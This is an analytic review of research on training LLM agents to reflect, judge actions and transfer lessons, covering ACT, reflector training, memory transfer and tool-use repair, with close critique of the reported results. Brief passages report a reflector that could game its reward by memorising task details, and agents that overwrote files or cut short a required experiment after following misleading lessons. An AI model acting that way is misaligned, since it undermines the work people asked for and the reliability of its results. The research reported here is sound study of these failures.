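ACT is only a first stage. Imitation learning follows, and then, optionally, further RL. The finished agent chooses its actions directly, without comparing candidates.

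### Gains on agent tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from another family. The next table shows each pipeline with and without ACT as its first stage. ScienceWorld scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit for unfinished experiments. The other figures are success rates.

| Model and task | Imitation | ACT, imitation | Imitation, RL | ACT, imitation, RL |
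|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld (familiar) | 85.71 | 89.76 | 94.28 | 96.19 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld (unfamiliar) | 79.85 | 83.58 | 90.80 | 91.54 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 28.00 | 32.00 | 39.53 | 42.80 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 21.94 | 32.85 | 30.52 | 34.63 |
| Olmo, ALFWorld (familiar) | 62.62 | 74.52 | 81.67 | 87.14 |
| Olmo, ALFWorld (unfamiliar) | 56.97 | 67.41 | 77.11 | 83.83 |
| Olmo, WebShop | 12.87 | 14.80 | 23.40 | 24.13 |
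| Olmo, ScienceWorld | 8.10 | 10.40 | 12.44 | 21.67 |

ACT raised the score in all 16 comparisons, but the gains varied widely and some were tiny in absolute terms. On ALFWorld's 134 unfamiliar tasks, ACT added about nine successes to Olmo's full pipeline but only one to Qwen's. Each score averages three evaluation runs, which accounts for chance in how the agent samples its actions but not for differences between training runs.

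ACT adds a training stage, so Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen the same number of additional passes over the data without ACT. Doubling the imitation stage produced a ScienceWorld score of 22.01, far below the 32.85 with ACT, but a WebShop score of 31.40%, almost as high as ACT's 32.00%. Doubling the RL stage lowered all four scores, including ScienceWorld's, which fell from 30.52 to 20.14. This rules out longer RL as the source of ACT's gains, but because longer RL lowered the scores, the shorter pipeline without ACT is the fairer comparison.

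#### What the first stage has to contain

A second set of controls changed only the training method of the first stage, keeping the same pairs of actions and later stages. One used SFT to teach the right choice with no reasoning. Another kept the RL reward but dropped the instruction to reason. The third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the expert's action more likely relative to the alternative, again without written reasoning.

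| First stage (Qwen3-8B) | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.28 | 90.80 | 39.53 | 30.52 |
| SFT on the right choice | 94.76 | 92.78 | 37.73 | 30.10 |
| RL without reasoning | 94.52 | 92.54 | 38.47 | 28.12 |
| DPO | 93.57 | 90.05 | 41.40 | 33.56 |
| ACT | 96.19 | 91.54 | 42.80 | 34.63 |

ACT came first on three of the four tests. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, SFT on the choice and RL without reasoning did no better than skipping the stage, so the combination of reward and reasoning seems to matter on those tasks. DPO's result on ScienceWorld weakens this explanation, because DPO gained 3.04 points without any reasoning, compared with ACT's 4.11.

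The exception is the test in unfamiliar rooms, where SFT on the choice and RL without reasoning both scored higher than ACT. The larger of the two gaps is 1.24 points, or fewer than two tasks out of 134, so it doesn't show that the simpler methods transfer better. But this is the only test in the table that measures transfer, and ACT has no visible advantage there over methods without reasoning.

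#### Three methods that imitate reflection

Liu and colleagues also compared ACT with three methods that use SFT to teach written reflection: Early Experience, *SAND* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), and *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *SAND* samples several actions at each step, tries them, and trains the model to write out a deliberation before the expert's action. In Liu and colleagues' implementation of *Agent-R*, the model acts until it first departs from the expert's path, then trains on a record containing the mistake, a reflection on it, and the expert's way of finishing the task.

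ACT followed by imitation beat all three on every agent test with both models. The margin over Early Experience was small on Qwen in familiar rooms (89.76% against 86.43%) and much larger on Olmo (74.52% against 42.62%).

The Olmo result calls for some caution, because it puts Early Experience 20 points below plain imitation, whereas Zhang and colleagues found reflection better than imitation on all eight of their benchmarks with all three of their main models. SAND scored even lower on Olmo, at 36.91%, although Xia and colleagues report that it improved on their initial SFT model by an average of 20% on two agent tasks. Liu and colleagues built and ran all three baselines themselves. These methods may work poorly with Olmo, or the new versions may lack something the originals had.

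### From ALFWorld to mathematics and science

To test far transfer, Liu and colleagues took versions of Qwen3-8B trained only on ALFWorld's household tasks and evaluated them on GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. This training included no mathematical or scientific reasoning data.

| Training on ALFWorld | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None, no step-by-step prompt | 78.60% | 42.93% |
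| None, with step-by-step prompt | 86.93% | 51.52% |
| Imitation | 87.00% | 44.61% |
| Early Experience | 86.86% | 51.85% |
| SAND | 81.00% | 52.53% |
| Agent-R | 86.53% | 52.86% |
| Imitation, then RL | 87.07% | 52.36% |
| ACT alone | 87.73% | 53.37% |

ACT has the highest score in both columns. It scored 0.80 points higher on MATH-500 and 1.85 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than the untrained model with a step-by-step prompt. Those gains amount to four problems out of 500 and fewer than four questions out of 198.

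Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The standard error of a single run's score is about 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond, each roughly twice the gain. Averaging three runs reduces the error somewhat, but the untrained model's GPQA-Diamond score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.89 points, as large as the gain.

ACT's lead over other trained models is even smaller. It beat RL without ACT by 0.66 points on MATH-500, or about three problems, and by 1.01 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about two questions. It beat Agent-R by one question on GPQA-Diamond.

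ACT scored 8.76 points higher than imitation on GPQA-Diamond, but mostly because imitation lowered the model's score by 6.91 points. The evidence that ACT itself improved the model's ability is weak.

It is unclear why imitation training caused this damage. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on short records full of actions disrupts a model's tendency to reason at length, which they call "reasoning collapse". Yet imitation had no effect on MATH-500, which also requires long reasoning. In the one physics problem they show, the imitation model wrote 3.6 times as much as the ACT model before guessing wrong, so it hadn't simply stopped reasoning.

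The ACT model in the table had completed only the first stage of training. In familiar ALFWorld rooms it succeeded 62.14% of the time, compared with 96.19% for the full pipeline. The next stage is imitation, which lowered the untrained model's GPQA score. RL after imitation brought that score back up and might do the same here, but Liu and colleagues give no mathematics or science results for the full pipeline. We therefore don't know whether one model can have both the best household skills and the small gain in science.

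GPQA-Diamond is also closer to the training format than the other benchmark, since it asks the model to pick one of four options and ACT trains it to pick one of two. In one problem about the decay of a particle, the ACT model derived an answer and then added up the energies in the other options. It rejected two of them because they came to 130.0 and 135.3 units instead of the required 139.6. The untrained model solved the same problem but checked the options less systematically. If the ACT model often checks options this way, that would be a case of judgement carrying over, though perhaps mainly to tests that supply the possible answers. Counting how often each model checks its options, before and after ACT, would help settle this.

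### Is choosing between actions self-reflection?

ACT covers only part of the loop of attempt, reflection and retry. The model has to reason about which of two actions is worse, and one of them is an action the untrained model would have taken. But the training doesn't tell the model that this action is its own, show it any result, or have it try again.

Agent-R comes closest to the full loop, since its training records include a mistake, a reflection and a recovery. Early Experience has the model look at its own alternative actions and their results, but it trains the model to deliberate before acting, not to look back on a failure.

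ACT is therefore better described as training in evaluation, one component of reflection. In the 2023 experiments on finding and fixing errors, models were poor at locating their own mistakes. ACT trains something close to the ability to locate them, one step at a time. On 400 new pairs of ALFWorld actions, the untrained Qwen model chose the expert's action 45.00% of the time, and the ACT model chose it 86.50% of the time.

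Liu and colleagues used the same pairs to check whether the written reasoning matters. When they made the ACT model choose without reasoning, its accuracy fell only to 80.75%. So most of the improvement in judgement doesn't depend on written reasoning, although the reasoning helps somewhat. When they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, as if the model had written it, its accuracy fell to 50.75%, while the untrained model's fell to 2.25%.

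That resistance would be valuable in a self-reflecting agent, because models in the *Who Flips?* experiments gave up correct answers more often when told they had written the opposing argument themselves. But a bad argument still cut the ACT model's accuracy by more than a third on ALFWorld pairs, the kind it trained on.

Practice in choosing also made the model better at acting. With ACT alone, Qwen's success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 59.45%, up from 39.30% with a step-by-step prompt, though results varied widely between runs. Olmo's barely rose, from 10.94% to 11.94%.

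The finished agent also shows hints of reflection. In one ALFWorld task, it tried twice to put a clean spoon on a dining table while still standing at the sink. It then noted that nothing had happened, worked out that it needed to walk to the table first, and did so. An imitation-trained agent in a similar position repeated a failed action more than 30 times. However, the agent that recovered had also been trained with RL, which rewards recovery whether or not ACT came first.

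Liu and colleagues tested the ALFWorld-trained model on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond only by having it answer the questions, which measures its policy rather than its ability to judge its own work. A direct test of that ability would have asked the model to judge pairs of actions from WebShop or ScienceWorld, or to find the faulty step in a mathematical solution.

### Rewarded judgement against imitated reflection

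Liu and colleagues conclude that rewarding a correct judgement works better than training a model to reproduce a fixed explanation. Their agent results support this, subject to the doubts about the baselines. The difference is much less clear for transfer to other domains. SAND lost 5.93 points on MATH-500, but Early Experience and Agent-R stayed within half a point of the untrained model, and all three scored slightly above it on GPQA-Diamond. Early Experience, which adds reflections to imitation, also avoided almost all of the drop in GPQA score that plain imitation caused.

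ACT also differs from Early Experience in using RL instead of SFT and choosing instead of explaining. A control could separate these two changes by rewarding the model in the first stage for producing the expert's action without seeing an alternative. If that worked as well as ACT, the benefit would come from RL rather than judging. The published results don't include this control, or MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond scores for any of the other first stages.

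Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) provide some independent evidence in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, where they trained models to predict their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer an arithmetic problem correctly, but with a short misleading statement added, they answer wrongly in nine and ten of ten trials, respectively. When asked beforehand whether the statement would change their answer, both say no. Running a model on both versions of the problem shows whether its prediction was right, so training can reliably reward accurate self-judgement of this kind.

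The benchmark has nine types of question, such as how likely the model is to answer correctly or which part of a prompt matters most. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than a simple rule that ignores the details of the example, and 1 is perfect. Zeng and colleagues trained models on a single type, estimating how often an edit to the prompt would change the answer, and then measured the average over all nine:

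| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | 0.108 |
| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then RL | −0.110 | 0.104 |
| RL | 0.070 | 0.129 |

The order agrees with Liu and colleagues' results. RL on one type of question raised the average across types, while SFT on the same problems lowered it, and subsequent RL did not fully reverse the drop. The gain from RL was small for Qwen, and transfer depended on the type of question used for training. Training Qwen on other single types gave averages from 0.070 to 0.119, compared with 0.108 without training.

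But SFT failed mainly because of answer format rather than poor judgement. The fine-tuned Llama model had learned one form of answer so thoroughly that it could no longer produce the others, so on unfamiliar types of question it often wrote gibberish, which scored zero. Format also explains part of RL's success. When Zeng and colleagues trained with RL on a mixture of question types, better predictions accounted for 88% of Qwen's improvement but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS-20B's. The rest came from giving more answers in a form the scoring program could read.

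The SFT experiments also suggest why imitated reflections might protect a model. Qwen's average fell to −0.166 when the training text contained only the answer, and to −0.013 when an explanation written by Claude Haiku 4.5 came first. A stock sentence saying whether the change was likely to matter did just as well, at 0.003. So the explanation's content may not have mattered, and having some text before the answer may be enough to limit the damage. This would fit the GPQA results for imitation and Early Experience.

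Taken with the ACT results, this supports the conclusion that RL on a narrow task tends to leave a model's other abilities intact, while SFT on a narrow task can damage them, especially when the target text contains no reasoning. It doesn't support the broader claim that rewarded judgement transfers and imitated reflection does not. RL and SFT can also work together. In ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B reached 98.5% when RL followed Early Experience, compared with 93.8% when it followed plain imitation.

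Neither study shows that what the models learn is specific to themselves. Zeng and colleagues asked Llama and Qwen to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and Qwen predicted Llama's better than Llama did. The pattern isn't consistent, because in another pairing Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour best. But a model can evidently do well on such questions by knowing how language models generally behave.

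ACT doesn't seem to depend on a model's own mistakes either. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on pairs containing the 8-billion-parameter model's alternatives, and its success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms rose from 83.58% with imitation alone to 91.04%. They didn't also train it on its own alternatives, which might have helped more. But the gain from another model's errors suggests that ACT teaches a model which actions are bad in a given situation.

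## Learning lessons for tasks not yet seen: reflectors in ALFWorld and MiniHack

Most reflection training changes the weights of the agent that does the task, so a higher score on a new task could come from a better policy rather than better reflection. Shalev and colleagues keep the actor's weights fixed and train only a reflector, which writes instructions for tasks the actor hasn't seen. If the actor does better with a trained reflector than with an untrained one, the improvement must come from the text in its prompt.

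### One chance at each task

Their set-up, In-context Training, is a loop:

1. The actor tries a batch of three or five tasks of one type, such as cooling an object and putting it away. It gets one chance at each.
2. The reflector reads the actor's instructions and the full record of these episodes, including every action, the environment's replies and whether the attempt succeeded. It writes an analysis and a new set of instructions.
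3. The actor follows the new instructions on a fresh batch of the same type, and the loop repeats.

After each rewrite, the actor also tries a fixed set of evaluation tasks. The loop stops after ten rewrites and keeps the instructions that scored highest on that set. Both roles use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model SimuAgent uses. Shalev and colleagues released MetaGym, a Python library that runs such loops. It treats a set of instructions as one action and the resulting batch of episodes as one observation.

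In a published example from ALFWorld's Cool and Place tasks, the actor had failed three times to find a potato or a plate. The reflector, which had been trained only on tasks that did not involve cooling, then generated advice to consider the fridge when an object needs cooling.

The reflector trains with GRPO. It writes eight sets of instructions from the same record, the actor replays the old batch under each set, and the actor's success rate is the reward. As in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, the goal is to help with future tasks, but the reward comes from tasks the reflector has already seen. A reflector could therefore earn it by noting where a potato was in one of those tasks. The reflector's prompt discourages such notes by asking for instructions that will help in future episodes, but it doesn't penalise them. Scoring each set on fresh tasks of the same type would have rewarded general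 lessons directly, though with a noisier signal.

The tests use only task types absent from training, to rule out memorised instructions. In ALFWorld, four types were used for training and two for testing. This split comes from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trains one model to act and reflect over three attempts at the same task. In MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games on a grid, four types were used for training and four for testing. The MiniHack types are fairly similar, since most involve finding an object and using the right command on it. The training types included eating, wielding and wearing, and the test types included reading, putting on and zapping.

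### Results on held-out task types

The table gives average success rates and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Task type | Initial instructions | Untrained, 3 episodes | Trained, 3 episodes | Untrained, 5 episodes | Trained, 5 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | | |
| Cool and Place | 13.3 ± 4.3 | 42.4 ± 10.9 | 49.2 ± 10.1 | 38.8 ± 12.0 | 48.0 ± 15.0 |
| Pick Two | 27.7 ± 6.5 | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 42.5 ± 7.2 | 28.3 ± 6.1 | 41.2 ± 7.6 |
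| **MiniHack** | | | | | |
| Dark | 35.0 ± 7.2 | 48.4 ± 5.8 | 51.9 ± 4.0 | 42.8 ± 9.7 | 48.1 ± 3.5 |
| Read | 29.1 ± 6.4 | 34.7 ± 4.1 | 38.4 ± 5.4 | 32.2 ± 5.9 | 40.0 ± 5.4 |
| PutOn | 24.8 ± 5.2 | 26.6 ± 9.0 | 30.0 ± 4.7 | 22.8 ± 10.0 | 34.1 ± 2.2 |
| Zap | 10.4 ± 5.8 | 18.8 ± 5.6 | 14.1 ± 3.5 | 23.1 ± 7.9 | 27.8 ± 4.5 |

The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points with three episodes and 8.5 with five. Part of the larger gain is due to the untrained reflector scoring lower with five episodes than with three on every type except Zap. The trained reflector's five-episode score was on average 4.9 points above the better of the two untrained scores for each type.

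Only four of the 11 gains are more than twice their standard error, and the gain on Cool and Place with three episodes is not one of them. The number of comparisons that show a gain is better evidence than any single comparison.

The exception is Zap with three episodes, where training lowered the score by 4.7 points. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to the task's difficulty. At the initial success rate of 10.4%, about 72% of three-episode batches contain no success to learn from, compared with 58% of five-episode batches. But the untrained reflector faced the same shortage of successes, so the shortage doesn't fully explain why it did better than the trained one.

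#### The best of ten

The comparison with the initial instructions favors the reflectors. The initial instructions' score is an average over 40 measurements, whereas a reflector's score is the best of ten, selected and measured on the same tasks. Selecting the best of ten this way raises the score through luck alone.

The standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much luck could have raised the scores. If the loop had measured the initial instructions ten times on MiniHack's Dark tasks and kept the highest score, that score would average about 46%. The corresponding figures are 39% for Read, 33% for PutOn and 19% for Zap. The untrained reflector with three episodes beat only the first of these, so its rewrites in MiniHack may have taught the actor very little. By contrast, luck would have raised the initial score on Cool and Place to about 20%, far below the 42.4% that the untrained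 reflector reached. Training then added 6.8 points.

Trained and untrained reflectors both had ten tries, so the comparison between them still holds. But the fixed evaluation set provides coarse structured feedback, in the form of a reliable success rate for every version of the instructions. The final choice of instructions depends on these rates, although the reflector never sees them. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may not have such an evaluation set. They report only the winning instructions, so it isn't clear how good a typical rewrite was.

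The same problem affects the finding that the reflectors kept improving after the fourth rewrite, even though their training sequences contained no more than four. In ALFWorld, 55% of the best instructions came after the fourth rewrite with three episodes and 45% with five. In MiniHack, the shares were 32.5% and 37.5%. If all ten versions were equally good, about 60% of the best instructions would come from the last six, which is more than any of these shares. The published curves plot the best score so far, so they can't fall even if later versions are worse.

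### From MiniHack to ALFWorld

Shalev and colleagues also used the reflectors trained only on MiniHack to write instructions for all six ALFWorld task types. The actor is again the same frozen model, so this tests whether skill at writing useful lessons carries over from MiniHack's dungeons to ALFWorld's household tasks.

| ALFWorld task type | Untrained, 3 episodes | Untrained, 5 episodes | Trained on MiniHack, 3 episodes | Trained on MiniHack, 5 episodes |
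|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and Place | 89.1 ± 4.7 | 87.8 ± 2.6 | 86.6 ± 4.6 | 83.4 ± 4.2 |
| Examine in Light | 66.2 ± 9.2 | 61.5 ± 8.4 | 64.6 ± 12.0 | 73.1 ± 8.6 |
| Clean and Place | 56.7 ± 8.6 | 50.7 ± 11.1 | 39.6 ± 6.6 | 57.8 ± 5.8 |
| Heat and Place | 25.0 ± 8.8 | 21.9 ± 8.0 | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 40.6 ± 11.9 |
| Cool and Place | 42.4 ± 10.9 | 38.8 ± 12.0 | 27.6 ± 6.6 | 34.0 ± 6.0 |
| Pick Two | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 28.3 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 5.1 | 35.0 ± 5.0 |

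With five episodes, the trained reflector scored 7 to 19 points higher than the untrained one on four task types and 4 to 5 points lower on the other two. Shalev and colleagues call the two reflectors comparable on those last two types, but the gap on Pick and Place is nearly three times its standard error.

With three episodes, the reflector trained on MiniHack did worse than it had before training on all six types of household task, by 8.5 points on average. On Pick Two, its best instructions out of ten scored 25.4%, below the initial instructions' average of 28.2% in this test.

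The untrained reflector did better with three episodes than with five on every ALFWorld task type, and three episodes also take less work to collect. Anyone deciding whether to train a reflector should therefore compare the trained version with five episodes to the untrained version with three. In that comparison, the trained reflector is noticeably ahead only on Heat and Place (15.6 points) and Examine in Light (6.9). The two are practically level on Clean and Place and Pick Two, and the trained reflector is behind by 5.7 points on Pick and Place and 8.4 on Cool and Place. Its average advantage is 1.7 points. The lead on Heat and Place and both deficits exceed twice their standard errors, but the lead on Examine in Light does not.

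Shalev and colleagues attribute the three-episode reflector's failure to sparse training rewards. When none of the eight rewrites leads to a success on the replayed batch, GRPO has no training signal, and this happens more often with three tasks than with five. This explanation is plausible, but they trained only one reflector per condition, and the standard deviations cover only the test runs. A second three-episode reflector might have transferred better, or a second five-episode one worse.

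Reflectors still did better on ALFWorld tasks when they were trained on ALFWorld rather than MiniHack. On Cool and Place with five episodes, the reflector trained on ALFWorld scored 48.0%, the untrained one 38.8% and the one trained on MiniHack 34.0%. On Pick Two, the MiniHack reflector gained about half as much as the ALFWorld one.

A control in which the reflectors read episodes from an unrelated task would help show what carried over. If a MiniHack reflector still wrote equally good household instructions, it would have learned a good general style of instruction rather than how to learn from experience. The fridge example suggests that the reflectors use what they read, but it is only one example.

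### Reflections that combine several tasks

*SAMULE* trains its separate reflector by SFT on reflections that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. Each reflection combines three levels of analysis: what went wrong in one attempt, which types of error recur across attempts at the same task, and what failures of one type have in common across tasks.

On TravelPlanner, a set of trip requests with budgets and other constraints, the actor with the trained reflector met all the requirements in 20.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for *Reflexion*. With fixed lessons about each error type in place of the trained reflector, the actor reached 9.4%. General lessons therefore helped, but less than a diagnosis of the particular attempt. The actor had up to four attempts at each request, so the result doesn't show whether a lesson from one trip improves the first plan for another.

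*SAMULE* also tested the effect of the reference answer, which SimuAgent's experiments never isolated. Leaving it out of the reflections lowered the score only from 20.0% to 18.3%. Using it at the second level as well as the first lowered the score to 15.6%, possibly because a reference plan is one of many valid plans and draws attention away from other errors. The rates fit a test set of 180 requests, so these differences are three and eight requests.

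### Rules for a familiar set of tools

Written lessons can also carry over without training. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The method is unrelated to Experiential Reinforcement Learning, despite the similar name. A GPT-5-mini agent tried 244 tasks once each. After each task, it read the record of its attempt and the outcome, then wrote a rule with a trigger and an action.

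In one failed attempt, the agent entered people's names where the email tool required addresses. The resulting rule was to look up and check each address before sending. For each new task, the stronger model GPT-5.2 chose the 20 most relevant rules, and the agent received them in its prompt. The 76 test tasks used the same apps but entirely different contacts, files and events.

| Added to the agent's prompt | Carrying out tasks | Searching | Average |
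|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| Full records of earlier attempts | 41.7% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
| Relevant rules | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| Relevant rules, from failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| Relevant rules, from successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

The 7.8-point gain is about four of the 48 tasks in the first group and two of the 28 searches, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain. The gain is also an example of near transfer, since a rule about the email tool still holds when only the contacts change.

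Allard and colleagues then withheld the outcomes, so the agent had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. It judged correctly 70% of the time, and the gain from its rules fell from 7.8 points to 2.9. The record still included the phone's error messages, so this test removed only the final pass/fail signal. Light and colleagues saw no such loss in software repair, where agents could run tests along the way.

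Another variant let the agent use the rules it had collected so far while it worked through the 244 tasks. It did better on those tasks, but its final rules were less useful on the test tasks (50.7% against 56.1%). Allard and colleagues suggest that a guided agent makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so it never learns about the basic ones. In-context Training also uses a guided agent, since each new batch of episodes comes from an actor that already follows the latest instructions.

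The benefit was much smaller on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, where the success rate rose from 36.7% to 38.0%. On the telecom tasks, the rate fell from 30.0% to 28.3%, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 10% to zero. The agent in these tasks has to guide a user who also operates a device, so a rule that worked with one user may not work with the next.

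### Lessons that crossed between coding benchmarks

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested a longer step. Their agent worked on six coding benchmarks, from short competition problems to machine-learning research, and on each one it could draw only on memories from other benchmarks. It received the three memories most similar to its plan or task. Kim and colleagues stored the same experience in four formats, listed here from the most concrete to the most general, with results for GPT-5-mini:

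| Format | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Average single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Commands and their output | 53.4% | 43.8% |
| Reusable sequence of commands | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Summary with reasons for the outcome | 54.6% | 45.1% |
| General insight | 56.0% | 45.4% |

More general formats helped more. The headline gain of 3.7 points is 18 of 491 tasks, seven of them in a benchmark about replicating scientific papers. The gain was 1.9 points for a single attempt, which is how most people would use an agent. Two other models also improved with general insights, by 2.0 and 1.2 points per attempt.

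Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the cases in which insights had turned a failure into a success. Most of the help came from working habits, such as inspecting files before editing them, making small changes, writing a quick test and keeping to the required output format. Algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. In one case, an insight from a competition problem recommended writing a short test directly on the command line. The agent applied this advice and fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, that it had failed to fix without the memory.

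In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about skill files, which contain written procedures for an agent. They judged that the skill file gave the agent a steadier procedure in 65.7% of the cases they examined and supplied missing knowledge in 4.5%.

These habits are good candidates for wider transfer, but the six benchmarks share a command line, programming languages and ways of checking code. Advice to write a quick test is useful in all six because each allows testing, but it would be of little use for a task like writing a condolence letter.

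### Lessons that did harm

The most damaging lessons were concrete procedures applied to the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld's tasks about finding living things, in which a memory system retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar but was actually the opposite. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on tasks that an agent without memory solved. Adding links that mark opposite goals largely fixed the problem.

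Kim and colleagues found milder versions of this. One agent took a routine for writing a single file in R and used it in a C++ project, where it overwrote existing files without checking their structure. General insights could also mislead agents. One agent that was supposed to train five good models had an insight about checking that the necessary files exist before a long experiment, and it treated this as a reason to do only a short trial run. In other cases, advice about testing made agents overconfident, and they relied on their own superficial checks instead of the task's requirements.

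A lesson can also cover too much. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, compared lessons from whole tasks with lessons from single steps, using 11 models and three benchmarks of office, app and data work. Each agent's score is relative to the same agent without memory:

| Lesson drawn from | Stored as text | Stored as code |
|---|---|---|
| A whole task | −1.2 points | −4.1 points |
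| One subtask | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

The averages obscure some sharp drops in success. On a benchmark of everyday apps, code from whole tasks reduced GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 27.3% to 1.0%. Feng and colleagues also found that success first rose and then fell as lessons became relevant to a wider range of tasks. A lesson as general as "Be careful with files" applies to every task but is too vague to help with any of them. The best predictor of success was a lesson's breadth multiplied by how closely it matched at least one real task.

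The evidence on learning from failure is mixed. Rules from failures did best in Gaia2, but Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that agents given skill files distilled from five failed attempts scored below the agent without memory in all six comparisons, while agents given files from five successes scored above it in all six. These results may be compatible, since a search agent can benefit from knowing which approaches to avoid, but an agent following a file based only on failures still has no procedure that works.

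One way to limit the harm is to use a lesson only after the agent has failed without it. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, do this with lessons stored as adapters, small sets of extra weights that a program can load and remove. After a failure, the model reflects, writes up to 24 short training examples and trains an adapter on them. In GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, 28 adapters made from easy questions raised the number of harder questions solved from 35 to 44 out of 86. A plain second attempt would have raised it to 37, so the lessons account for about seven of the nine extra solutions.

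Loading the wrong adapter made the agent worse than it was without one. The first attempt always uses the unchanged model, so a bad lesson cannot spoil an answer that was already right. But this only works if a grader, a user or the agent itself can tell whether the first attempt failed.

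## Tool-use agents trained on faulty feedback: Agent-Reflex

When a unit test fails or a simulator reports an error, an agent can usually assume that it made a mistake. A failed call to an online tool is harder to interpret, since the agent may have left out a booking number or the server may be down. A tool can also return wrong data that looks right. This feedback is structured but unreliable, so an agent can reflect on it carefully and still draw the wrong lesson.

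### Repairing a failed tool call

In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) start with tools that report errors truthfully. They train a model to write a short reflection diagnosing a failed call, followed by a corrected call. They created training examples by taking conversations with correct calls and making a call too early, repeating one, omitting one that a later step needs, or corrupting a call's inputs. In one example, the agent tries to arrange ground transport for a business trip before booking the flights and hotel, and gets an error because the drop-off address isn't settled. The reflection explains that the bookings must come first. A language model drafted the error messages and reflections, and two annotators spent 18 days editing the reflections.

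During RL, each response is then scored against a reference. The corrected call must match exactly, while the diagnosis earns credit for being close in meaning to the reference diagnosis. A reflection can therefore earn some reward even if the corrected call is wrong, unlike in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*.

| Model | BFCLv3 conversations, untrained | BFCLv3 conversations, trained | Calls repaired at first try, untrained | Calls repaired at first try, trained |
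|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.12% | 7.12% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.00% | 14.88% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.25% | 20.75% | 9.6% | 14.9% |

The repair test uses about 1,000 new calls broken in the same four ways, and the best trained model repaired only 15% of them on the first try. With five tries, Llama repaired 26.4%, compared with 16.9% after SFT and 12.6% with only a prompt asking for a reflection.

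BFCLv3 is the better test of transfer, because its 800 multi-turn conversations come from another benchmark. The gains were 16, 31 and 36 conversations, but the main results don't separate familiar tools from unfamiliar ones. Gains were small (0.5 to 2 points) where a necessary tool was missing, the same situation in which Early Experience's reflection training did not reliably help. Su and colleagues compare several RL algorithms on their reflection data, but they don't compare RL with and without reflections, so the contribution of reflection remains unknown.

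Related work fills some of these gaps. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns errors made during RL into new training problems, and reports that the approach generalises to tool descriptions the model has not seen. *ReGRPO* (2026), a different method from SimuAgent's ReGRPO, has GPT-4o write reflections that must cite evidence from the failed call, such as empty text from a badly cropped image.

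The best control comes from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which trains agents to operate desktop applications. When something had already gone wrong at the start, the untrained agent had a recovery score of 19.9%. Training on successful attempts raised it to 23.6%, and training on recoveries from the same workflows raised it to 35.2%. On tasks that began without an error, the agent trained on recoveries solved 24.5% within three attempts, compared with 13.8% for the agent trained on successes. So training on recoveries can help more than training on successes, at least within one kind of work.

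In Su and colleagues' data, the agent's call always causes the error, and the error message is accurate. A model trained only on such cases may learn to change its call after every error, even when the server is overloaded and the model should wait and send the same call again.

### What unreliable tools do to an agent

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much noise hurts the performance of 24 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. It added noise to τ²-Bench's customer-service conversations and to VitaBench, a set of tasks in food delivery, shops and travel. Some simulated users became vague or contradicted themselves, and some tools failed or returned incomplete or misleading results. A language model generated the noise from instructions tuned to disrupt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving every task solvable. An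 attempt counted as a success only if the outcome was right and the noise never diverted the agent from the task.

On average, the models' scores fell by about a fifth. Unreliable tools lowered scores more than unclear users did. GPT-5.2's score on τ²-Bench fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer what a user meant, but has no other source for the information when a tool's output is missing or wrong.

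In most scenarios, reasoning models lost a larger share of their score than models without extended reasoning, often because they treated the noise as a meaningful clue and built an argument around it. Reflection may carry the same risk, since thinking more about a false observation can produce a more persuasive wrong diagnosis.

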